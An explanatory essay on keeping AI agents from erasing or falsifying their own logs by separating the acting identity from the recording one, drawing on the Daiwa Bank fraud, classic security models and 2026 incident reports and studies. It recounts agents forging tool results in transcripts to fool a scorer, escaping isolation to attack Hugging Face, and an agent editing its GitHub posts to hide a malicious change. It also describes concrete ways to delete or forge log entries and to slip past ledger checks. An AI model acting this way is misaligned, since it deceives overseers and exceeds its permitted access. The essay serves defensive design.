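# Keeping AI agents from erasing or falsifying their own records by separating the identity that acts from the identity that records

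## The principle and where it comes from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and other software carries it out. Companies use agents to write code, run servers and handle customers' money. They also keep logs, time-ordered records of what each agent did, to help find errors, settle disputes and trace attacks. An agent that can write to where its log is stored can delete entries, alter them or add false ones. The remedy is to have one identity act and another record, with neither able to do the other's job. The operator (the organisation that runs the agent) sets up accounts and keys to enforce this split, so that the record stays true however the model behaves. Bookkeepers divided work among clerks this way long before computers, and the idea entered computer security in the 1970s and 1980s.

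### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose a company sells goods online and lets an agent handle refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent reads the message, looks up the order and issues the refund through an outside payment service. The agent also has its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), where it can run commands, for example to search a spreadsheet of orders.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program that takes a defined set of arguments. The model only produces text, so to refund an order it writes a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the refund tool and gives the order number and amount. The harness, which the paper calls the agent runtime, is the software that runs the model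 as an agent. It parses the tool call, runs the tool and adds the result to the messages the model reads before its next step. The harness usually writes the log as well. After each refund, it might add a line with the time, order number and amount to a file on the virtual machine. A record that the agent or its harness writes is an agent log.

Computer systems attach permissions to identities, meaning accounts, roles or keys. A permission allows some kind of operation on some object: reading a file, say, or creating a refund. The refund agent acts under at least two identities. Its commands run under a user account on the virtual machine, and its requests to the payment service carry a secret key. Now suppose that the harness runs under the same user account as the agent's commands. That account owns the log file, so one command is enough to remove every line about an order:

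`sed -i '/order-5512/d' refunds.log`

The customer still has the money, and the log no longer has the entry. Nobody had to break into anything.

An operating system normally prevents ordinary users from erasing or falsifying a log by giving it to an account they cannot use. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an ordinary user and the harness to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to everything else. But in all four agents they tested (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw), file access control ran at the same privilege level as input processing, so an attacker who takes over the part that reads messages also reaches the part that guards the files.

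Telling the model to leave the log alone is a weak substitute for separating the two identities. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave three language models an explicit rule that dangerous actions need approval, then had them rule on a set of cases five times. They permitted the action in 349 of 447 readable decisions on the dangerous cases, or 78.1%. Jing tested dangerous operations in general rather than log editing in particular, but there is no obvious reason to expect models to follow a rule about a log file more reliably.

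### The two restrictions

Call the identity under which an action happens the actor, and the identity that writes the record of it the recorder. The principle restricts both:

- The actor holds no permission to write, change, delete, redirect or switch off the independent record, and cannot obtain one.
- The recorder holds no permission to perform the actions that it records, and cannot obtain one.

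An independent record is a record of the agent's actions written by an identity that neither the agent nor its harness can use or control. The agent log can remain alongside this record and will often hold more detail, but it cannot serve as proof against the agent.

Each verb in the restriction on the actor prevents a different kind of tampering. An actor that can write entries can invent a refund that never took place. One that can redirect the record can leave every old entry intact while sending new ones somewhere nobody looks, and one that can switch recording off can hide its actions without editing anything. The actor still causes entries to appear, since each refund triggers one, but the payment service writes them. The actor chooses the amount it asks the service to pay, but it cannot make the service record 40 dollars when 400 moved.

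"Cannot obtain one" is the demanding part. Write P(x) for the permissions that an identity x holds, and P\*(x) for everything x can reach by using them: reading a key from a file, taking on another role, changing permission settings, replacing a program that another identity runs. Let L be the set of operations that write, change, delete, redirect or switch off the record, and A the set of actions that the record covers. The principle then requires

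P\*(actor) ∩ L = ∅ and P\*(recorder) ∩ A = ∅.

Someone who reads only the list of permissions is checking P, which is a weaker test than P\*. The refund agent's account may have no permission to write to the log store, where records go after the recorder writes them. But if the agent can read a settings file that contains the recorder's key, it passes the check of P and fails the check of P\*.

The rule that the recorder cannot act gets less attention, perhaps because it seems odd to worry about the party that keeps the books. But if a logging service's key can also create refunds, an attacker who takes over the service can pay out money and leave out the entry, which is the original problem on another machine. Even if nobody is dishonest, a disputed refund is harder to trace because either identity could have made it. With both restrictions in place, a hidden theft requires both identities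 to be dishonest, because the recorder can falsify entries but cannot move money, and the actor cannot hide the entry for money it moves.

### Separation of duties in bookkeeping

Accountants call the general idea separation of duties. As Jing notes, it began in accounting and financial workflow, and current security standards have adopted it. Usually, one person authorises a transaction, another holds the asset and a third records what happened.

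The simplest case is a storeroom where a manager approves the release of goods, a storekeeper hands them over, and a clerk keeps the stock book. If the storekeeper steals a crate, the book lists one more crate than the shelf holds, and a count will reveal the gap. A count will also reveal a false figure written by the clerk, who has no crate to show for it. But if the storekeeper also keeps the stock book, he can hide the theft by writing "damaged, written off". The dangerous combination for the record's accuracy is therefore holding the goods and keeping the book. An agent with a refund key and a writable log is in the same position as that storekeeper.

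Under separation, the storekeeper can still take the crate, but the theft leaves a discrepancy that someone can find by counting the stock. Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same actions in both directions to find entries that appear in only one. It is only as good as the independence of the two records, and a Japanese bank lost a great deal of money because its records were not independent.

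### Toshihide Iguchi at Daiwa Bank

According to Time's *A Blown Billion*, Toshihide Iguchi started as a record-keeper, spending eight years on back-office paperwork for government-bond trading at Daiwa Bank's New York branch. In 1984 the bank made him a trader and, because the office was small, left him in charge of the books. This broke the restriction on the recorder, because the person who kept the records could now also trade.

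Iguchi also headed the branch's custody department, according to the Federal Reserve's charges against Daiwa (1995). A custody department keeps securities for the bank and its customers, and receives or delivers them when somebody trades. Another bank, Bankers Trust, held the Treasury bonds on Daiwa's behalf. It reported to Daiwa's custody department rather than directly to Daiwa's customers (Zawya, 2006), so in practice it reported to Iguchi.

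Early on, Iguchi lost about 200,000 dollars on bonds. To cover this and later losses, he sold Daiwa's and its customers' securities out of the custody account. *Dark secret of Mr 52* (Usborne, 1995) described how he hid the sales. The sales slips came to Iguchi, who left the secret trades out of the books and entered profits he never made. Bankers Trust sent correct monthly statements, but according to the FBI these reached him first. He threw them away and forged replacements on Bankers Trust stationery. One statement he submitted put the account at 4.6 billion dollars. After he confessed, Daiwa finally asked Bankers Trust directly, and the figure was 3.5 billion.

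Bankers Trust, the custodian, kept a true record the whole time, in a ledger Iguchi could not access. But he controlled the path between that ledger and its readers. When the branch compared its own books with the custodian's statements, it got those statements through Iguchi. The Osaka District Court later found this method of confirming balances inadequate. The restriction on the actor therefore has to cover redirecting records as well as editing them.

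The official sources agree on the size of the loss but differ slightly on the dates. In the Federal Reserve's order, Daiwa acknowledged losing about $1.1 billion, though Usborne reported that Iguchi's lawyer put the figure nearer $650 million. In his confession, Iguchi dated the losses from 1984 to mid-1995. The regulators' joint statement, in the FDIC's *Regulators Terminate the U.S. Operations of Daiwa Bank, Ltd. Japan* (1995), gives 1983 to September 1995. Osaki and Wada's *Commercial Law*, which summarizes the Osaka court's September 2000 judgment, gives 1984 to 1995. Much of the Federal Reserve's account consists of allegations based on Iguchi's confession, but he pleaded guilty in October 1995 and told a judge that he had doctored bank records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Daiwa Trader Enters Guilty Plea, Implicates Bosses* (1995).

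Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a Senate committee that examiners had warned Daiwa's management years earlier against letting Iguchi both trade and account for his trades (Los Angeles Times, *Banking & Finance*, 1995). The branch's senior managers told the Federal Reserve in writing that they had separated custody from trading, but according to the regulators' joint statement, they kept operating without that separation. Shortly before that statement, Usborne still reported that Iguchi had given up trading in October 1993 and moved to settlements.

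Even a genuine move of that kind would have been a poor fix, because it would have taken away his power to trade but left him in charge of the records of nine years of his own trades. An operator makes the same mistake by stopping an agent from issuing refunds and then giving the same account the job of maintaining logs. The restriction on the actor has to cover its past actions for as long as anyone relies on the records of them.

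Daiwa's senior management also failed in a way that no division of jobs would have prevented. They learned of the losses on 24 July 1995 and, according to the regulators, directed staff to conceal them from the US authorities for almost two months. The regulators then ended the bank's US operations. A court in Osaka held eleven directors liable, one of them for as much as $775 million, and recognised for the first time that directors have a duty to build a system of internal control.

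### Two ancestors in computing

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned bookkeeping practice into a model for computers. Their paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, observes that businesses mostly want to keep data correct, whereas the military's main concern is secrecy. In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change important data only by running transformation procedures, which are programs that a responsible person has certified to take the data from one valid state to another. The system stores a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and somebody must certify that this list respects separation of duties. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. Each procedure must also log enough information to reconstruct the operation, and the log must accept new entries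 but no changes to old ones.

For the refund agent, the refund tool is a transformation procedure and the company's accounts are the data it protects. The agent's ability to run commands breaks the model, because the agent can use `sed` to edit a file without going through any certified procedure. The Clark-Wilson model also has the program that performs an operation write the log entry. That works if users cannot alter the program, and Clark and Wilson could expect a purchasing clerk not to edit the source code. With an agent, the program may be a harness that runs on the same machine and under the same account as the agent's commands, so the agent might be able to alter it. Clark and Wilson also acknowledged that separation of duties fails when the people holding the separate duties collude, as Daiwa's managers later demonstrated.

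The older source of the principle is Anderson's (1972) *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. Until then, the main defence had been a barrier around the whole system. Anderson's panel instead considered a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can run their own programs, which fairly describes a subverted agent with a command line.

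The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Every time a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. The list can take the form of a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the refund agent's row, the cell for the log store should contain no way to write or delete. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

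- It must be tamperproof, since otherwise an attacker changes the check and security is gone.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the other two requirements hold.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, much as a reference monitor would. But programs relied on the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. The supervisor itself would also fail as the monitor, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large, and successful break-ins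 had already shown that it was not tamperproof.

A reference monitor controls access rather than keeping records, but its requirements carry over to a recorder with little change. Tamperproofing corresponds to integrity, which means that nobody has changed or removed entries since the recorder wrote them. "Always invoked" corresponds to completeness, which means that every action in scope has an entry. These can fail separately. If the refund agent finds a second route to the payment service that the recorder does not see, every existing entry stays intact, but the record is missing whatever the agent does through that route. The natural way to get completeness is a gateway, a component that every action of a given kind must pass through to take effect. The recorder should also be small and have only one job, so that an assessor can read it from end to end, which is usually not possible with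 a harness full of third-party extensions.

Anderson also noted that the concept assumes that the system has correctly identified every user, that physical security and communications are sound, and that the hardware works. The first assumption matters most for agents. If two agents share one refund key, even a flawless recorder cannot identify which of them paid the customer.

### Approval is a different control

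Many people associate "separation of duties" with approval, where a second party must sign off before an action can happen. Recording, by contrast, establishes that the action happened. An operator may well want both, but neither can replace the other.

Jing's system for agents is mostly about approval. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate rules on it, an executor carries it out only if the gate approves it, and an auditor reviews the ledger afterwards. On a benchmark of 313 cases, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.3% when the agent acted directly to 7.7% with the full system. Much of the final drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came from confining the agent with an operating-system sandbox. These figures measure which actions got through, not whether the ledger was complete. Jing measured that separately, with worse results. The ledger lay outside the area the agent could write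 to, yet even without an attacker it silently lost entries when several processes wrote to it at once. It lost 9.66% of entries with two writers and 31.32% with eight.

A list of approvals also cannot replace a list of actions. An early version of Jing's system blocked only 77.8% of an agent's attempts to reuse an approval, until Jing made each approval valid for a single use. Suppose a manager at the refund company approves a payment of 400 dollars and the agent sends it three times. The approval log has one correct entry, but the company has paid 1,200 dollars. Recording actions cannot replace approvals either, because even a perfect recorder would log all three payments without stopping any of them.

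Jing's executor also records in the ledger that it has used up an approval. This is a reasonable defence against the agent, because the agent cannot reach the ledger. But the executor then both acts and records, so an attacker who subverted it could carry out an action and omit the entry. An operator who adds an approval gate therefore still has to decide which identity writes the record.

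## What the record has to withstand

Before choosing who writes the record, an operator needs to know how records fail. A true record has one entry for every action in scope, with the right actor, the right details and the right time. Take a refund of 400 dollars on order 5512. The record of it can go wrong in six ways:

- The entry disappears after the recorder has written it.
- The amount in the entry changes later from 400 dollars to 40.
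- The refund goes through and nothing ever writes an entry.
- The log gains an entry for a refund that never happened, or the entry for a real refund gives a false amount from the start.
- The entry describes the refund correctly but carries another agent's name.
- Recording stops at two o'clock and the agent goes on issuing refunds until five.

Deleting or altering an entry breaks integrity, and a missing entry or a stopped recorder breaks completeness. But an entry that was false when the recorder wrote it, or that carries the wrong name, can pass both tests, because nobody has changed it since and the action does have an entry. Locking the log store against later edits only preserves the false entry. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI put false entries of this kind into their own records.

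### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

That month OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

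OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's network. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran on an unreleased research model. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's written reasoning, tool calls and tool results during a run.

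The agents cared about their transcripts because of how they expected OpenAI to grade their work. Within hours, they had worked out how to compute the flags without exploiting anything. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read each transcript and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. The transcript of an agent that had already seen its flag was therefore incriminating.

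At least 20% of the agents studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think the true share is higher, because the AI model that searched the transcripts seems to have applied the criterion narrowly. Earlier, looser counts, which included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, gave about 50%. In the cases the investigators saw, whenever an agent's reasoning gave a purpose for manipulating the transcript, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

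The agents feared a check that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test was graded only on the flag, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the one it had computed. Never grading an agent on its log therefore probably won't remove the temptation, because expecting a reader was enough to create it, and operators keep logs so that someone can read them.

### What happened to each record

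Each agent's commands ran in a container, a sealed-off compartment on a larger machine. Agents could find log files of their own actions there, and they commonly edited or deleted them. Up to this point separation worked as intended, because these changes had no effect on the transcripts, which OpenAI logged by a different mechanism. The agents usually understood this. One noted in its reasoning that the files it could change were "Not source of truth", and another considered deleting them anyway in case it helped.

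At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls that did not happen as shown. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print the word REAL, but the result reads SPOOFTEST. On 9 July agents could add false text to a genuine result, and two days later they could make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. They looked for larger deceptions and found none, but they knew that their search had missed some cases and that a good enough forgery might be undetectable.

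OpenAI controlled where the transcripts were stored, but this did not keep them accurate because the entries were already false when they arrived. The transcript recorded each command as reported by the software that carried out tool calls, and some agents had gained control of part of that software. Similarly, Daiwa's branch checked its books against statements that Iguchi had handled.

The forgeries were exposed because the agents had to take preparatory steps, which their transcripts recorded before the forgeries took effect, and because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. Agents may not be so open next time, and at least one of these agents wondered whether anyone logged its reasoning.

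Agents that had already seen their flag needed more than this, because they had to remove something already in the transcript. Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to rewrite earlier entries, but none that succeeded by 13 July, when the period they investigated ended. They could not rule out later success, because agents broke further into OpenAI's infrastructure between 13 and 19 July.

Entries also went missing without any tampering. Containers occasionally reset to an earlier state, which wiped recent activity from the agent's transcript and memory. The investigators estimate that resets removed 3 to 4% of what agents did after finding the message board. An unknown share of the transcripts also end too early. In one case, a background program that an agent had started posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript stopped. The investigators thought the agent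 was probably still running, but they could not rule out that only its container was. The transcripts also did not give times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. When they tested their method on known times, it was typically off by 12 seconds, but by about nine hours in the worst case.

The message board filled some of the gaps, because messages survived resets that wiped the record of sending them. One agent found messages it did not remember writing. When the investigators drew 100 messages at random, they found the exact action behind 93 of them and traced six more to an agent or its script without finding the action. They could establish that the transcripts were largely complete only because the board was a separate record of the same activity.

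The board couldn't reliably show who had written a message, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name, which triggered an unintended action. Agents responded by adding digital signatures, which tie a message to whoever holds a secret key, and at least 19 of them published keys that day. Even then, one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. OpenAI's own systems had a related weakness. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the incident that many research workloads had shared a single Artifactory credential until early July.

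OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator permissions on the cluster of machines that ran it, and later gave the copy to the investigators. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw none succeed. They judged it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the copy, partly because the agents had little reason to. The operator of a refund agent should not have to rely on a judgment about the agent's motives.

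OpenAI staff erased an earlier version of the board when they rebuilt Artifactory, which heavy agent activity had knocked out on 4 July. The rebuild cleared the messages as a side effect, and the leaders handling the outage did not yet know what the board was or why it mattered. OpenAI stated that it preserved the old system's storage, but Wijk and colleagues saw none of the board's activity between 26 June and 6 July except what one agent's transcript revealed.

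Hugging Face's records connected the two companies' investigations. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. These records resemble the custodian's ledger in the Daiwa case, except that the agents had gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, so a record held by another company was not automatically out of their reach.

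### Two accounts of the same logs

OpenAI and the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, published on the same day, and their statements about the logs do not obviously agree. OpenAI wrote that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool trajectories (the sequence of tool calls and results) affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues wrote that agents altered outputs in "our actual transcripts", which OpenAI had supplied.

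The two accounts don't conflict on rewriting old entries, since neither found a successful case. Whether they conflict on entries that were false from the start depends on which logs OpenAI meant. The statements contradict each other if OpenAI's graders and monitors read the same transcripts as the investigators, but can both be true if the graders and monitors read another log, drawn from a source the agents could not influence. Neither account identifies the logs precisely enough to settle this. Wijk and colleagues guessed that a scorer checking for cheating would have received transcripts like theirs, which would suggest a conflict.

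OpenAI's sentence could also be true just because there was no reader for a false entry to mislead. The grader in this test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, and OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors of agents' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. The investigators' finding is safer for a log designer to plan around, because it concerns identified transcripts with visibly false contents.

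The two accounts agree more closely on motive, as OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. But this finding is less well supported than the finding of false entries. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. They could not rule out that it misled them. It is much harder for a person to check that something hardly ever appears in all those transcripts than to check a suspicious tool result against the text around it.

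Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that OpenAI agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for roughly two months. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, and the tips they exchanged included ways to hide their behaviour from human monitors. ExploitGym is therefore not enough to conclude that agents falsify records only to deceive machines.

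### The AI Security Institute incident

Later in July 2026, an agent covered its tracks in front of people during a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

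In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A human reviewer rejected the code.

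GitHub stored this record, but the agent could edit its own contributions without breaking into GitHub. Keeping a record on somebody else's server doesn't protect it from an agent whose account can rewrite it. The refund agent could likewise edit its own log entries if the company kept the log in a shared document or a ticketing system where authors can revise their comments.

Attribution also failed on GitHub, where one agent was behind several identities and other accounts had more than one agent behind them, so account names alone could not show how many agents took part. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an agent in a separate run published the credentials of its own GitHub account so that other agents taking the test could use it. AISI confirmed that later agents found and used accounts and material left in this way.

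AISI could reconstruct events because it had other evidence. Its network monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff then reviewed the runs using automated transcript scans and expert reading. The alert came on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. No monitoring built for the evaluation was active while it ran. AISI and GitHub later removed material the agent had left behind. This was sensible, but a clean-up also removes evidence, so investigators need their own copy before it starts.

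The agent's intent in editing its posts is harder to establish. AISI concluded that the agents acted to complete their assigned task and that deception emerged as a by-product. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were sufficient. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. According to iTnews, the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably real, yet it appears to have decided that the developers were part of the test. The altered post is the same whether the agent meant to deceive a real person or a character in an exercise. Asymmetric Security, in an October 2026 report, also could not say whether concealment was deliberate.

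### Designing for any cause

The container resets at OpenAI show why a control on records should guard against both accidental and deliberate loss. Resets happened by themselves and wiped recent entries. One agent that had seen its flag considered triggering a reset on purpose, because it would leave a clean transcript. The investigators found no sign that any agent managed this, but said they might have missed a successful attempt, since the reset would have wiped the evidence. An accidental gap and a deliberate one could look identical. If OpenAI had copied each entry out of reach before a reset could wipe it, the entries would have survived either kind of reset and the investigators would not have had this doubt.

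Suppose the refund company finds a payment of 400 dollars on order 5512 with no matching entry in the agent log. The agent may have deleted the entry because it was working for a thief, or because it expected a grading program to mark it down for large refunds. Or the virtual machine may have restarted before the harness saved the entry, or two processes may have written at once and lost one entry, as happened in Jing's ledger. The company will want to know which of these happened before it decides whether to retrain the model, call the police or fix a bug. It needs the missing entry in every case, and it will have a better chance of finding the cause if the entry exists.

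Instructions and training can make an agent less inclined to tamper, but they don't protect its records from a restart. Backups help after a restart, but they also copy any entry that was false when it was written. The incidents of July 2026 suggest that the design should start from stricter assumptions. The agent may control everything on its own machine, including the software that reports what its tools did. It may use other agents' accounts or let them use its own. Its machine may lose recent data at any moment, and a well-meaning engineer may wipe the store. The record of the 400 dollars has to survive all of this, which rules out any record whose only source is the agent's own machine.

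## Choosing who writes the record

When an agent handles a customer's refund request, a recorder could log the refund at several points. The customer's message and the model's reply usually travel over the network between the harness and the model's hosting provider. The refund tool then starts a process or opens a network connection on the agent's machine. Some component uses the company's secret key to prove that the request is genuine. The request may pass through a gateway before it reaches the payment service, which moves the money. The recorder's position determines which part of the refund it captures and which people or programs could corrupt it.

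### The agent and its harness

In the weakest arrangement, the model writes its own log line after each refund, so it can leave out a refund or record it incorrectly. A harness is more reliable because ordinary code writes an entry for every tool call. It also has more context than any other recorder, since it has access to the customer's message, the model's reasoning, the call and the result. But according to Pirch and colleagues, most agents keep this log in a simple file that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite.

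In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents that run on a developer's own computer: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Each tool had its own access checks, so a file write that the file tool refused went through as a shell command. Blocking a harness's file tool from accessing `refunds.log` therefore does not protect the log. All three agents also accepted a forged entry in a saved transcript and loaded it as a user message when the session resumed. Someone who can write to the refund agent's transcript could plant a refund request that way.

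Harness logs can be incomplete even when nobody tampers with them. *Agent-Warden* (2026), a paper on tracking agents' processes and files, notes that an application's own trace may omit actions taken by generated scripts, compiled programs and child processes. If the refund agent writes a script that issues ten refunds and then runs it, the harness may log only the command that started the script.

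### Checking a harness's record

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked whether someone who was not present at an agent's run could check the record the harness left. They first audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it. The other thirteen kept no such log.

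A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company searched separately and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts; on the other, it gave partial credit where the first model gave none. Neither found an exception. Human annotators re-judged only other parts of the audit, not these sixteen verdicts, and agreed with the first model on 26 of 33, just under the researchers' 80% target. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

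A hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, would not fix such a record, because it only reveals edits made after an entry is written. The researchers added a hash chain to aider, an open-source coding harness, and then made aider falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In 14 others, it added a claim, which the model never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because it fingerprinted whatever the harness wrote.

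*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains in general terms why sealing cannot reveal an omission. An outside party's fingerprint covers only the entries that the audited party submits, so the entries and the fingerprint still verify when an action is left out. The paper also notes that one authentic entry can be enough to prove that an agent broke a rule, but proving that it never did requires a record that would have shown any violation. This difference matters when choosing a recorder. A partial record will help if the refund company only wants to catch some thefts, but the company needs a complete one to assure its auditors that there were none.

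SWE-agent, another widely used harness, lost entries without any modification. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, or a call with an argument that SWE-agent did not accept, the harness rejected the reply and requested another, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the saved records were missing 37 of 412 tool calls (9.0%), spread over 19 runs. The model had sent 21 of these alongside other calls, 14 had a rejected argument, and the researchers could not explain the other two.

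The harness had refused nearly all of these calls, so what was missing from the records was mostly attempts rather than completed actions. Someone investigating a theft would still want to know that an agent had tried to send three refunds at once, and each of these records looked complete. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

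### What careful readers missed

Dai and colleagues then tested whether a careful reader could make up for the lack of a second record. They gave Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro records of coding tasks, along with the output of the failing test before the run and the final code changes, neither of which the harness had written. The models named the software fault that the agent had worked on in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs respectively, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code.

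They were much worse at noticing that a record was false. The researchers removed, changed or added one item in each of 115 records. Sonnet, the best reader, flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the untouched originals. DeepSeek also flagged 49% of the altered copies, but 20% of the originals. Gemini flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, judging by majority vote among three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

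Omissions were especially hard to spot. When the researchers asked outright whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet flagged 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged honest records more often than those with a missing reply, 11 of 14 compared with 8 of 14. The false claim about passing tests was easier to catch, and Sonnet flagged all 14 cases and DeepSeek 11. But when the researchers asked Sonnet only what had happened, as people looking into a disputed refund will usually do first, it repeated the false claim as the agent's own report in all 14.

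The models also labelled too much of their evidence as independent of the agent. Each had to quote the passages it relied on and label those that rested on something other than the agent's own words. Compared with a mechanical check of who had written each passage, the share labelled this way was 18 percentage points too high for Sonnet, 55 for Gemini and 46 for DeepSeek. An operator therefore can't rely on a model reviewer to identify which parts of a log to trust.

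### A ledger outside the harness

To address this, the researchers kept a second record, which they call a ledger. A proxy (a program that relays traffic) sat between the harness and the model and logged every request and reply. A separate process logged each program that started and each file that changed. Scripts then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Items found only in the ledger had been left out of the harness's record, and items found only in the harness's record had been invented or altered.

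| Records tested | Falsified records reported | Honest records flagged as false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| aider, made to write falsely as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Records the researchers used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | not measured |
| New records, with a second company's model | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exemptions added later |
| New records, with a third company's model and all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
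| Two more harnesses under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The result of 64 out of 66 is the most persuasive, because the researchers committed every rule before those runs existed. The checks also reported missing items in 15 of the 84 honest records, but those items really were missing, because SWE-agent had dropped the calls. The rules were also strict enough to raise an alarm, since the checks flagged all 199 honest records that the researchers compared with the ledger of a different task.

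Harnesses save some text that never reaches the model, such as the output of the last command before a run ends. The 37 false alarms show that an operator would have to add an exemption to the scripts for each kind of such text before relying on this sort of comparison. The researchers had not foreseen every kind.

They also gave DeepSeek the rules and the ledger and had it try to get one invented item past the checks in each of 100 records. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence succeeded, because the checks tested only whether the ledger contained the text, not how often. The same gap in a refund log would let a harness enter one real refund twice. A stricter rule, which generally let each ledger item match only one entry, caught all 50 attempts in a second round but flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness.

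The ledger also had to be out of the harness's reach, but at first it was not. In the earlier runs, the harness inherited the ledger's database credentials and could have inserted rows under the other writer's name, though none of the five harnesses did. A check of P\* finds this kind of indirect permission, which a check of P misses. For the runs with the third company's model, the researchers gave the writers separate database roles and blocked every network route except the proxy. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The overhead was low, with the proxy adding about 1.2 milliseconds to a typical call and the ledger taking up 2.78 times the space of the records it checked.

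But a proxy also gives attackers a new target. LiteLLM's *Security Update* describes a suspected supply chain attack in March 2026 on its software for routing model traffic. Someone published two versions with malicious code in the proxy, possibly after taking over a maintainer's account. Such code could change messages before the proxy logs them, so the operator has to vet the recorder's software as carefully as the agent's.

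### When the harness lies to the model too

If a harness gives the model a false result and writes the same result in its own record, a proxy that logs the model's traffic cannot expose the falsehood. The proxy logs the false result too, so the two records agree. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents gained control of part of the software that reported the results of their tool calls.

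Dai and colleagues built this case by modifying a harness called mini-SWE-agent so that a failing test appeared to pass, both to the model and in the record. In 11 of 14 runs, a test failed and the harness had a result to falsify. The log of model traffic contained the false result, but the separate log of processes included each test program's exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system to show whether it succeeded. The exit codes revealed the falsification in all 11 runs and raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

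In two of the runs, the code was still broken at the end. Sonnet correctly judged both unfixed when it saw only the harness's record, but judged both fixed when it also saw the ledger. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show how a second record can mislead if its contents came through the same harness.

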